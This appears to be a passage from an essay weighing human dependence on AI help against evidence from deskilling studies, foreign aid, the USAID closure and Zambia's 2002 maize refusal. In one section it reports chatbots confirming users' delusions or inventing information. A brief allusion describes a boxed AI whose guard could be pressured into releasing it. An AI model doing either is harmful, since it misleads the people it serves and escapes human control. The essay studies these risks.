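If hospitals close their laboratories because the AI keeps producing cures, people may be unable to manage when it stops. Research on foreign aid has examined this kind of dependence in whole countries. Keeping some laboratories open is a better response to this danger than refusing the cures.

### Achievement when help is always available

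In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford describes what people lose when someone else does the work. She argues that an achievement has two parts, a process and a product. The process must be difficult, and it must bring about the product competently, meaning the person must understand well enough how their actions lead to the result. The product need not be worth much. Climbing a mountain can be a great achievement even with nothing useful at the top, because she thinks much of the value comes from exercising the will and reason in doing something hard.

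Help from an AI can remove both the difficulty of a task and the person's understanding of it. A woman who is given a proof she asked for has the same theorem as someone who worked on it for ten years, but she has achieved very little. Alpöge's case is less clear. He worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and presumably found it hard, but he can't yet explain the argument from start to finish, so he only partly meets Bradford's competence condition. The dispute over OpenAI's results bears on whether mathematicians as a group lose understanding in this way.

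People don't have to refuse help whenever it makes something easier. A surgeon's work wouldn't be a greater achievement if done with a blunt knife. Tools often let people attempt something harder than before, as astronomers did once computers took over their arithmetic. Help threatens achievement when the helper can also do that harder task and any harder task they turn to next.

Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of this in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if technology had solved all practical problems. Losing paid work is the lesser difficulty, because people could fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. But a drug might keep them fit without exercise, and a machine might raise their children better than they could. Bostrom uses the term "deep redundancy" for this condition, in which no human effort is needed for anything. He does not conclude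 that such a world would be bad, since people could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty, keep up traditions and set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.

Chess gives some support to this. Programs have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, yet people still play, and tournaments ban computer help. Players in effect refuse that help during games but use the same programs to train. They can do this because nothing outside the game depends on who wins. A doctor who turned down a better diagnostic system to keep her work meaningful would leave her patients with worse diagnoses. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also question whether people can find satisfaction in a purpose they preserve by adopting constraints just to stay relevant. In many hobbies they clearly can, but there is no evidence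 yet on whether such purposes alone would be enough for them.

The legal scholar Joshua Krook argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that once an AI makes better decisions than people in every area of life, deciding for oneself will seem irrational because it leads to worse results. Society would then put everyone under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot. Krook assumes that no reward could make up for this loss of autonomy, and compares people who accept it to the "happy slaves" that defenders of American slavery claimed to have seen.

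Krook's comparisons to slavery and guardianship prove less than he wants. Slaves could not refuse, whereas people can by definition turn down a capability gift. A court appoints a guardian because someone is unable to manage, not merely because a banker would invest their money better. People can be much worse than an AI at running their lives and still be good enough at it to have the right to do so. But Krook may be correct that they would stop exercising that right and then find that they had lost the skill, and this claim can be tested.

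### Skill loss among people who use AI

The study that news reports cite most often, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and each had done more than 2,000 examinations. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

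Using the system did not make up for this loss of skill. With it on, the doctors' detection rate in these four centres was 25.3%, which is not significantly different from their rate before AI. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up a possible response to the loss as "who cares if more cancer is identified". That would be a good answer if the doctors had done better with the system than they used to do alone.

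However, the study has serious weaknesses. It was not randomised, and Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients before and after differed in several ways and that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The centres with the best earlier results declined the most, which would also happen if those results had been partly luck.

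A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change between the two periods without AI in either group.

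Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, so they may have relaxed on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether and may have recovered their old habits. If so, the Polish doctors lost attention, which comes back, rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma. However, the trial was too small to rule out a slight lasting loss, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI only in the Polish study.

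Experiments with students and programmers isolate the cause better, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did much better during practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Students who used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

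Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some of these people were given a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The people who had been given the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so people who skipped a problem had not wanted to try it.

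Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and her colleagues had excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. A second experiment tested all 585 participants beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. The effect on performance therefore looks real but modest, and the effect on persistence is less certain. Some of the difference is also unsurprising, since the group without AI had just had more practice at fractions.

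Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The gap was widest in questions about finding errors in code. Programmers need this skill to check what an AI writes, so help of this kind can weaken people's ability to judge the next capability an AI offers them.

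It was also hard to find people who would do without the assistant. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings.

These experiments lasted minutes or weeks. The main evidence on longer periods is an older study of accountants by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, which Scientific American also describes. The accountants had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than ten years. When their company took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

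### Help that leaves people more capable

How people use an assistant seems to matter more than whether they have one. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
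| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The groups were tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the keener ones may have asked better questions. The fractions experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People who said they had used the chatbot for hints later solved 76% of the problems on their own, compared with 65% for those who said they had asked for answers. But people who were given the chatbot and did not use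 it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had one. Neither of these groups used AI, so the gap must come from differences between the people in them, or from chance.

Better evidence comes from studies in which the researchers chose the kind of help. Bastani's hints avoided most of the harm but did not make students better than those without AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports that, among 274 participants, those who received ChatGPT's help with mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The help was written in advance, so participants could not ask the chatbot for the next answer. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) likewise reports that an AI mentor can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it is not allowed to give answers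 and has to ask about their strategy.

Beginners may also benefit from help that only points something out. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later work of doctors who had first trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better, though the study covered only six doctors. Still, it makes sense that a box drawn around a polyp would teach a trainee what to look for, because the trainee sees the polyp too.

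In all of these designs, the learner still does the part they are supposed to learn. But a tool that withholds answers is less useful to someone who only needs the answer. A programmer who will never use Trio again may be right to let the assistant write the code. People who want to keep a skill can accept help only in this form, but they may find that hard to stick to if the answers are one click away. Yudkowsky discusses this kind of temptation in another essay, *Devil's Offers*.

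### Decisions that people hand to a chatbot

People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It argues that a lost skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

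Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to look for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over important decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

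Some users had the AI write all their romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and sent them with few or no changes. A few later expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Yudkowsky's distinction fits these cases well. The message may have had the effect the user hoped for, but the user had no part in choosing the words, and the recipient was responding to somebody else.

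Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. People's approval at the time is therefore poor evidence that help leaves them in charge, and a company that trains its models on such ratings may make the problem worse. Cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users had chosen to rate, and Sharma and his colleagues do not know why. The study can't show how often people lost control of a decision, because it covers single conversations and someone who asks what to do may then ignore the advice. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found clear signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs. They think this is probably a lower limit, because people who regret a decision may not go back to tell the chatbot.

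### What the evidence implies for much stronger systems

No study has tested help from a system that is far better than people at everything. The closest thing to evidence on whether an AI's strength matters is *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). It found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. But the researchers think this may be because coursework rarely needed the extra ability, so we can infer little from the result about a system that can do what no teacher can.

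A more powerful AI could help people learn or give them less reason to. A superintelligent tutor might give students exactly the hints they need, leave them to work alone when that is better, and so teach better than any human. But a superintelligent assistant would also weaken the practical reasons for learning anything. The participants in today's experiments had some motive to learn, because they expected to need fractions or Python again. Children who grew up with a system that never failed might not have that motive, and an experiment lasting fifteen minutes, or even three months, can't show what they would be like at forty.

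The experiments also measure harm by testing people after taking the AI away. This is the right test if the help might stop, or if people need the skill to check the help. In those cases, they have good reason to accept it only on conditions, such as that some doctors regularly work without the system and that programmers learn to find errors before they delegate. If the help would continue forever and never need checking, a lower score without it would matter about as little as being unable to navigate by the stars. People could still object that they wanted to do some things themselves, which would be a good objection for the marathon and perhaps for the town budget, but not for the cure.

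## Dependence: what research on foreign aid shows

Losing a skill to an AI system does little harm while the system keeps working, so the risk depends largely on whether it might stop. No country has yet handed its administration over to AI and then had to take it back. But many poor states have relied on foreign aid for decades, and some have lost most of it within months. Economists have studied the effects of the aid on these states and, more recently, the effects of its withdrawal.

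### Use, need and dependence

A recipient is dependent on help if losing it would leave them worse off than if it had never come, because they have lost the ability to do without it. To tell whether someone is dependent, we therefore have to compare life with the help, life after it ends, and life if it had never come. The numbers in the table are made up and could stand for income, health or anything else the recipient cares about.

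| Recipient | If the help had never come | While it lasts | After it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer who borrows a tractor and keeps her oxen | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| A farmer who borrows a tractor and sells her oxen | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| A diabetic who receives free insulin | 5 | 70 | 5 |

A farmer who uses a tractor but keeps her oxen isn't dependent on the tractor, because she can go back to ploughing as before. She becomes dependent if she sells the oxen. A diabetic needs insulin more than any farmer needs a tractor, but he isn't dependent in this sense, because the insulin didn't take away an ability he used to have. This difference matters for refusal, because if he turned down insulin for fear of losing it later, he would bring that loss on himself at once.

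Dependence can also be worth the risk. The farmer gains only 5 a year by selling the oxen instead of keeping them. If the owner takes the tractor back, the farmer loses 20 a year until she has raised new oxen, or 100 if that takes five years. Selling is then worthwhile only if she has the tractor for more than 20 years. Accepting the tractor is a good decision either way, and the risk comes from selling the oxen.

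Two parties are interdependent when both would suffer from a break. A baker and a miller, for example, each have a reason to keep the other in business. *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack 2004) describes aid as partly interdependent, since donors may feel they have to keep lending to states that already owe them money. But the two sides risk different things. When a donor leaves, its staff lose their jobs, while people in the recipient country may lose their clinic.

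Bräutigam and Knack define aid dependence more loosely, as a situation in which a government cannot perform many of its core functions without foreign money and expertise. This includes states that never could perform them. Burundi had one qualified accountant in its entire public sector in 1990, so aid can hardly have destroyed an existing ability to keep accounts. Researchers cannot observe what a state could do without aid, so they use the amount of aid as a proxy for dependence. By that measure, many African states were heavily dependent. In 1999, aid equaled more than half of government spending in 17 of them, and 99% in Rwanda.

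### How aid can weaken a state

The best-known argument is that aid lets a government pay its bills without relying on its taxpayers. A government that relies on taxes needs its citizens to earn money and hand some of it over, and people who pay tend to ask what they are getting for it. Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid undermine political institutions?*, attribute this view to the economist Angus Deaton, who limits it to countries where aid is very large compared with the budget. Bräutigam and Knack compare such countries to states that rely on oil or minerals, and add that citizens often can't see what they should be asking about. For example, Tanzania's budget for 1996–97 left out 70% of the money that donors provided.

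The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo went further in her book *Dead Aid* (2009), arguing that aid to African governments feeds corruption and keeps countries poor. She suggested that donors announce an end to this aid in five years' time, but she exempted emergency relief. Deaton thinks that aid for health has saved many lives, and would like rich countries to do more to help poor people without going through their governments, for example through research into tropical diseases. Both object to money that replaces a government's own revenue year after year, not to all aid.

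Donors also compete for the few skilled people a poor country has. One agricultural project in Kenya hired seven economists away from the civil service at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government was paying about $250. Sometimes donors bring their own experts, who do the work themselves and leave without teaching anyone. Between 1985 and 1995, most donors in Mali ran their projects through special units outside the ordinary bureaucracy. This may well have improved the projects, but Malian officials got no practice at running them. The students in Turkey who practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave them answers had much the same problem.

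Aid can also let donors set a country's priorities. Bräutigam and Knack describe a country with 800 aid projects, where a donor study recommended cutting the number to 300 or 400. Three years later there were 2,000. In Ghana, senior officials each spent as much as 44 weeks a year on visits by donors checking on their projects. According to a World Bank study that Bräutigam and Knack quote, ministries in Zambia became passive once they understood that donors meant to set policy, since disagreeing with a donor would only have delayed the money.

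Aid also changes how governments budget. A minister who expects donors to cover any deficit has little reason to work out what the country can afford to maintain, and can open clinics whose nurses and medicines it cannot fund alone. *The institutional impact of aid dependence on recipients in Africa* lists unstable revenue among the disadvantages of relying on aid. The clinics are useful while the aid lasts, but when it ends, the government is left with buildings and staff it cannot pay for.

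These harms are not inevitable. South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana used aid to build up their civil services, and Bräutigam and Knack think more aid to Africa would often be better, provided donors deliver it differently. The mechanisms of harm are plausible, but aid could also plausibly help by paying officials properly or training accountants, so we need data to tell which effects have been larger.

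### Evidence that aid harms institutions

Bräutigam and Knack studied 32 sub-Saharan states between 1982 and 1997. They measured governance with an 18-point index of corruption, bureaucratic quality and the rule of law, which a commercial service compiles for foreign investors. Among countries with similar starting points, economic growth and political violence, those that received 17 percentage points more aid as a share of national income ended up about one point lower on the index. That result could be due to chance, because the sample is small and a gap this large would appear about 12% of the time if aid had no effect.

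Their result for taxes is statistically much firmer. Each extra percentage point of aid went with a fall of about a third of a point in tax revenue as a share of the economy. However, only 24 countries had the data, and the largest change among them was in Sudan, where tax revenue supposedly fell from 81% of GDP to 6.8%. The 81% figure is very hard to believe, so at least one country's data is probably wrong.

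Ghana doesn't fit their argument well. For nearly 20 years, aid paid for an average of more than 40% of its government's spending, and its officials spent most of their time on donors' visits. Yet its governance score rose from 3 to 10, one of the two largest improvements in the sample, and its tax revenue grew more than any other country's, from 4.8% of GDP to 13.2%. One country doesn't refute a finding about averages, but Ghana shows that a state can become more capable even with very high aid and very distracted officials.

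The effects of aid are hard to measure because donors do not hand it out at random. Aid may go to states that are already failing, which would make it look more harmful than it is. Some donors also reward governments that are improving, which could hide any harm that aid does.

Donors may change how much aid they give in response to a coup or a scandal. To keep such reactions from affecting the result, Bräutigam and Knack used a method called instrumental variables. They predicted each country's aid from facts such as its population, its income at the start and which European power had colonised it, then compared governance with the predicted aid instead of the actual aid. The estimated harm grew. Now 12 extra points of aid, rather than 17, went with a one-point drop in the governance index, and the result was statistically significant.

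The method works only if those background facts affect later governance through aid alone. In *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, Jones and Tarp (2015) consider this a strong assumption in the case of income, and they seem right. A country that was poorer in 1982 may have had more trouble building courts for many reasons unrelated to donors.

*The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) examined how foreign aid affected democracy in 108 recipient countries from 1960 to 1999. In countries at the 75th percentile of aid received over five years, such as Bolivia, Chad and Senegal, aid lowered scores on a 10-point index of democracy by between 0.6 and about one point. In countries at the 25th percentile, such as Chile and Turkey, the drop was around 0.1. Oil revenue reduced democracy scores far less than aid did.

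They also calculate that aid averaging just 1.9% of GDP over the 40 years would have taken a typical recipient from its initial level of democracy to none at all. This is hard to reconcile with Mali, which moved from military rule to contested elections in 1992 even though aid averaged about 7% of its GDP between 1970 and 1999. Such a large estimated effect from so little aid probably also reflects other causes, perhaps the Cold War, when donors supported friendly dictators.

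### Evidence that it does not

Jones and Tarp covered 104 countries from 1983 to 2010. They scored each country's political institutions by averaging five measures, including democracy, limits on the executive and the independence of judges. Extra aid worth 1% of GDP in one four-year period was followed by a score about 2% of a standard deviation higher in the next. (A standard deviation measures how much countries typically differ from the average.) Because institutions change slowly, these gains build up over time, to between 5% and 8% of a standard deviation in most of their estimates.

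Steady aid for governance, such as support for public offices and civil society, had an effect on institutions more than four times as large as that of aid in general. Aid for industry, farming and infrastructure was sometimes followed by worse institutions, though not consistently. Jones and Tarp do not insist that aid caused the improvements. When they compared the change in aid from the beginning to the end of the period with the change in institutions, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. They conclude that aid has done no systematic harm on average.

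The wider literature is split too. *Foreign Aid, Institutional Quality, and Growth* examines up to 116 countries between 1970 and 2010 and finds that political and economic institutions got worse in countries that received aid. *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa* finds a small positive relationship between the two in Africa. *The Amplification Effect* argues that aid makes democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial, in which case the average effect across both would reveal little about the effect on either.

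Some of the conflict may not be real, because the researchers measured different things in different decades. Bräutigam and Knack looked at how well officials did their work, whereas Jones and Tarp looked at the rules for choosing and restraining governments. A state can hold fairer elections than before and still have a health ministry that cannot order its own medicines. Bräutigam and Knack also studied mostly the 1980s and 1990s, while Jones and Tarp's positive result is clearer after the Cold War. Bräutigam and Knack's estimate of the harm was smaller for 1990–97 than for 1982–90, though the difference could be chance.

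The claim that aid ruins states in general therefore lacks good support. But these studies do not show that dependence is rare, because they compare states that were still receiving aid, and none measured whether a government could manage without it. Dependence may not show until the aid stops, just as a farmer who has sold her oxen can look fine until someone takes the tractor away.

### Giving people money

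Researchers can test how cash payments affect poor people's work much more reliably than how aid affects governments, because they can choose at random who receives the money. *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government programmes in Honduras, Indonesia, Morocco, Mexico, Nicaragua and the Philippines. It found no statistically significant fall in work, contrary to what critics of welfare often expect. Most of the programmes had conditions, such as sending children to school. About 56% of adults worked without the payments. With them, the pooled estimate was 0.4 percentage points lower, and working time fell by about five minutes a week from an average of 21 hours. The researchers estimated a 5% chance that a new programme would reduce employment by more than 2.3 points.

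These payments were about 4% to 20% of what a household consumed, too little to live on, and families seldom lost them by earning more. They were much more like Yudkowsky's flat gift, which leaves people every dollar they earn, than the top-up that makes their efforts pointless. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a gift that covers all of a person's needs or shrinks as they work.

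Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, tested larger sums. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three quarters of a year's spending, to each of more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen at random from 653 in an area of rural Kenya. It told people in advance that the payments would end. Some ten months after the last instalment, recipients were consuming more and owned more than similar households elsewhere, and the amount they worked had not changed meaningfully. Neighbours who had received nothing were also consuming 13% more, because recipients spent money in local shops and the shops paid more in wages. Prices barely changed. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50 in total.

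One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board, which is a reason for some caution, although the team registered its plans in advance. Taken at face value, the Kenyan result comes close to a direct test of dependence. After the help stopped, recipients were still better off, at least for a while, than people who had never had it.

Money may be safer than many other gifts because it leaves the work of using it to the recipient. A Kenyan family given $1,000 still has to decide what to buy and how to run the farm. When a foreign unit ran a project in Mali, the regular bureaucracy didn't have to do anything. This suggests that dependence comes more from how much of the work the giver takes over than from how much people receive.

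### The closure of USAID

On 1 July 2025 the Trump administration formally closed the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), the world's largest aid agency. It had already cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes earlier that year, according to Connecticut Public's *Study* (2025). DevelopmentAid's *One year on* reports that El Salvador, Honduras and Guatemala each lost at least 95% of the value of their programmes. Other donors, including Britain, Germany and Canada, did not fill the gap because they were also cutting their aid budgets.

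Direct evidence since then is still patchy. Kent writes in *One year on from dismantling of USAID* that HIV clinics in South Africa closed and medical programmes in Afghanistan ended. The news site Capital & Main reports a sharp rise in malaria deaths in northern Cameroon. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close the agency, have said that no deaths have been linked to the cuts. Daniel, Augustine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts*, describe the deaths of three children whose parents believe that the loss of American-funded medical services contributed. These cases cast doubt on Rubio and Musk's claim, but they cannot show how many people died because of the cuts.

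The large death tolls in the news come from models. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate that the fall in spending up to the end of the 2025 fiscal year may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. They calculated this from the drop in spending, not from a count of deaths, so the true figure would be lower if clinics found other funds or stretched their supplies.

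Projections for later years are even less certain. UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths by 2030* (2025) summarises a study that projects more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts remain in place, including over 4.5 million among children under five. Another study, which Kent describes, projected in early 2026 that cuts by all donors would cause 9.4 million deaths by 2030. Its total is a third lower even though it covers more donors, so the projections depend heavily on their assumptions. According to Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* (2026), a USAID spokesperson responded to a request for comment by attacking *The Lancet*, which had published the study, over its coverage of the origins of COVID-19.

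Most of these deaths show that people needed American aid, as a diabetic needs insulin, not that their countries should never have relied on it. A woman who dies because her HIV treatment stopped in 2025 might have died in 2010 if it had never started. According to the UCLA summary, USAID's funding helped save 91 million lives over 20 years. Even if all 14 million projected deaths occurred and every one counted against accepting the aid, accepting it would have been right by a wide margin.

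Some of the harm may be dependence in the strict sense. People who catch malaria repeatedly build up partial immunity, but they lose it after years of protection by bed nets and drugs. When that protection ends, they can be more vulnerable than if they had never had it. A health ministry that let a foreign agency run its supply of medicines may have no one left who knows how to order them. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the damage in 2025 came from such dependence.

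The speed of the withdrawal probably made things worse. Moyo wanted to give African governments five years' notice, which is enough time to train pharmacists, find other suppliers and raise a tax to pay for them, whereas a country can do very little in a few months. The people who relied on the aid also had no vote in the election that led to its end, and how well they had used it had almost no influence on the decision.

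### Zambia's refusal of modified maize

In 2002 drought and disease left nearly 13 million people in six southern African countries facing starvation. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified, through the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, refused the maize in August. The agency's director warned that the dispute could halt aid to a country where 2.4 million people faced starvation, according to The Western Producer's *World In Brief* (2002). When Zambia confirmed its refusal a few months later, the estimate had risen to three million, according to Mail & Guardian's *GM food refusal sets precedent* (2002).

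The government gave health and the environment as its reasons. According to the campaign group Third World Network, Mwanawasa pointed out that the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had not carried out formal safety assessments of modified food. Americans had been eating modified maize for several years without obvious harm, but Zambians eat far more maize than Americans do. Trade also mattered, because Zambian companies sold baby corn to British supermarkets and feared losing those customers if farmers planted some of the donated grain. In *The real story behind the food crisis in Zambia*, the campaign site GMWatch claims that the agency did not tell the government that some of the maize was modified until it was already in the country.

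Before Mwanawasa decided, the government held a national meeting on 12 August in Lusaka, the capital, with farmers, women's groups, churches, traditional leaders, members of parliament and the opposition. The meeting strongly advised refusal. The government also sent scientists abroad to study the risks. This was more public discussion than most gifts get before they are refused. But the people who would go hungry were mostly poor villagers in the driest regions, and a church leader in Lusaka could vote against the maize without being one of them.

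It is uncertain how much the refusal harmed Zambians. According to the magazine Grist, the finance minister said that Zambia would cover its whole shortage of 630,000 tons with conventional maize from Kenya and Tanzania. *No one dying because of GM rejection* (The Western Producer, 2002) reported that in November the government maintained that nobody was dying because of its decision, but the government had the most to lose if people were. Food aid averted famine across the region, though many people still went hungry. Even if no one starved, replacing food that had already arrived takes time, and the people with the least to eat had to wait for it.

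Zambia's neighbours Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe objected to American maize as whole grain but accepted it once it was milled. *Feeding the famine* (Zerbe 2004) lists them among the countries that rejected the maize, while other reports say they accepted it, and both accounts are partly true. Milled maize can't be planted, so milling protected their farms and exports while still feeding people. Zambia refused even the milled maize because milling didn't address possible health risks.

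If the government's real reason was fear for exports, milling the maize would have been enough and outright refusal was a mistake. If it sincerely feared for people's health, it had to weigh an unproven risk against certain hunger, and its case was weak for someone who might not live until the next harvest. In either case, refusal was tolerable only because other maize was available.

Refusing GM food did not end Zambia's dependence on food aid. In June 2004, with the ban still in force despite further shortages, News24's *Zambia refuses GM foods* (2004) described the country as largely dependent on Western food aid. Ending that dependence would have taken irrigation, grain stores and better harvests.

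### An administration run by AI

Suppose a small country accepts a company's free system for automating its administration and stops hiring officials. If 7% of the officials retire or leave each year, about half remain after ten years and less than a quarter after twenty. Those who remain have spent the time approving the system's decisions. The ministry has lost its skilled people even without the kind of poaching that donors did in Kenya.

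The other mechanisms apply unevenly to AI. An automated tax office might collect more than the human one, so the state would still depend on its citizens for revenue and have some reason to listen to them, unless AI had also replaced their labour. The effect on who sets priorities is a bigger worry. Zambian officials stopped thinking about policy when they saw that donors would decide it, and a minister who receives a complete and well-argued budget every spring may do the same, even if the system would follow instructions. The soft budget is also a danger, because once the government has spent the saved salaries on schools or lower taxes, it can't easily get the money back to pay officials again.

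If the company went bankrupt or its home government ordered it to stop, the country would be left without even the slow tax office it once had. Aid agencies have usually left some part of the state alone, but the company's gift could cover nearly all of it.

The farmer's calculation suggests accepting the system while keeping the ability to work without it, which usually costs far less than refusing the system. The country could go on recruiting and training officials, have them run one district by hand each year, and store its records in a form other systems can read. It could also require several years' notice before the service ends, although that promise is worth little if the company collapses. If the system saves a billion dollars a year and the spare officials cost a hundred million, the country still gains nine hundred million. It should be more willing to refuse if the giver forbids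 these precautions or if the country is too small to afford them.

The comparison with aid is limited because aid comes from many donors. Much of the harm that Bräutigam and Knack describe came from having so many, since officials had to deal with hundreds of separate projects. A single AI system would spare them the 44 weeks of meetings. But a country with twenty donors can play them off against each other and usually survives the loss of one, although several cut their budgets at the same time in 2025. A country with a single system lacks these protections. Twenty systems from different companies would help only if they didn't all run on the same model.

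Aid donors are human, so the people they help can learn to do what donors do. South Korea learned well enough to become a donor itself. A foreign accountant can train a local one in a few years and then go home. No amount of training would let officials match a superintelligence, so its help could never end the way successful aid does.

Officials could avoid dependence without matching the AI system, as long as they stayed as capable as they were before it arrived. A country could maintain that level with ordinary training, but after twenty years it might not be enough. By then every company might use AI to arrange its affairs, and a tax office that could handle the accounts of 2026 would be unable to follow theirs.

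## Harmful offers and paternalism

A country that fears dependence can decline a gift, or accept it and have its officials keep practicing the work themselves. Neither precaution helps if the offer itself does the harm. A harmful option is one whose mere availability makes a person worse off, even though they may decline it. This can happen because an offer can change a person's situation in ways that declining does not reverse. If so, there may be a case for withholding certain gifts altogether.

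### How an offer can harm someone who is free to decline it

Negotiators sometimes do better with fewer options. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. A seller who knows this can hold out for more. So the buyer makes a public, enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Giving up the option to pay more saves the buyer up to $4,000, unless the seller finds the third person and pays them to cancel the bet.

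The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extended the point beyond bargaining in his essay "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), and David Velleman applied it to assisted dying in "Against the Right to Die" (1992). Velleman gives the example of a night cashier who doesn't want to be able to open the safe. He is afraid of robbers, not of opening it by mistake, and robbers will threaten him only if they think he can open it. If they threaten him, he will sensibly open the safe and still wish that he had never had the key. The guard with a dying daughter, in Hippke and Learned's story about an AI system in a box on the moon, has the same problem, because nobody would pressure him if he couldn't let the system out.

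A new option can also change the options people already had. Annegarn's *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* cites Dworkin's example of a society that starts to allow work on the Sabbath. People may still rest that day, but they can no longer be sure that everyone else will. Dworkin also points out that once people can choose, they become responsible for what they used to leave to fate, and others will press them to choose "responsibly". His example is a test that reveals a child's sex before birth. A couple who would have been content with either sex now have to resist grandparents who want a boy.

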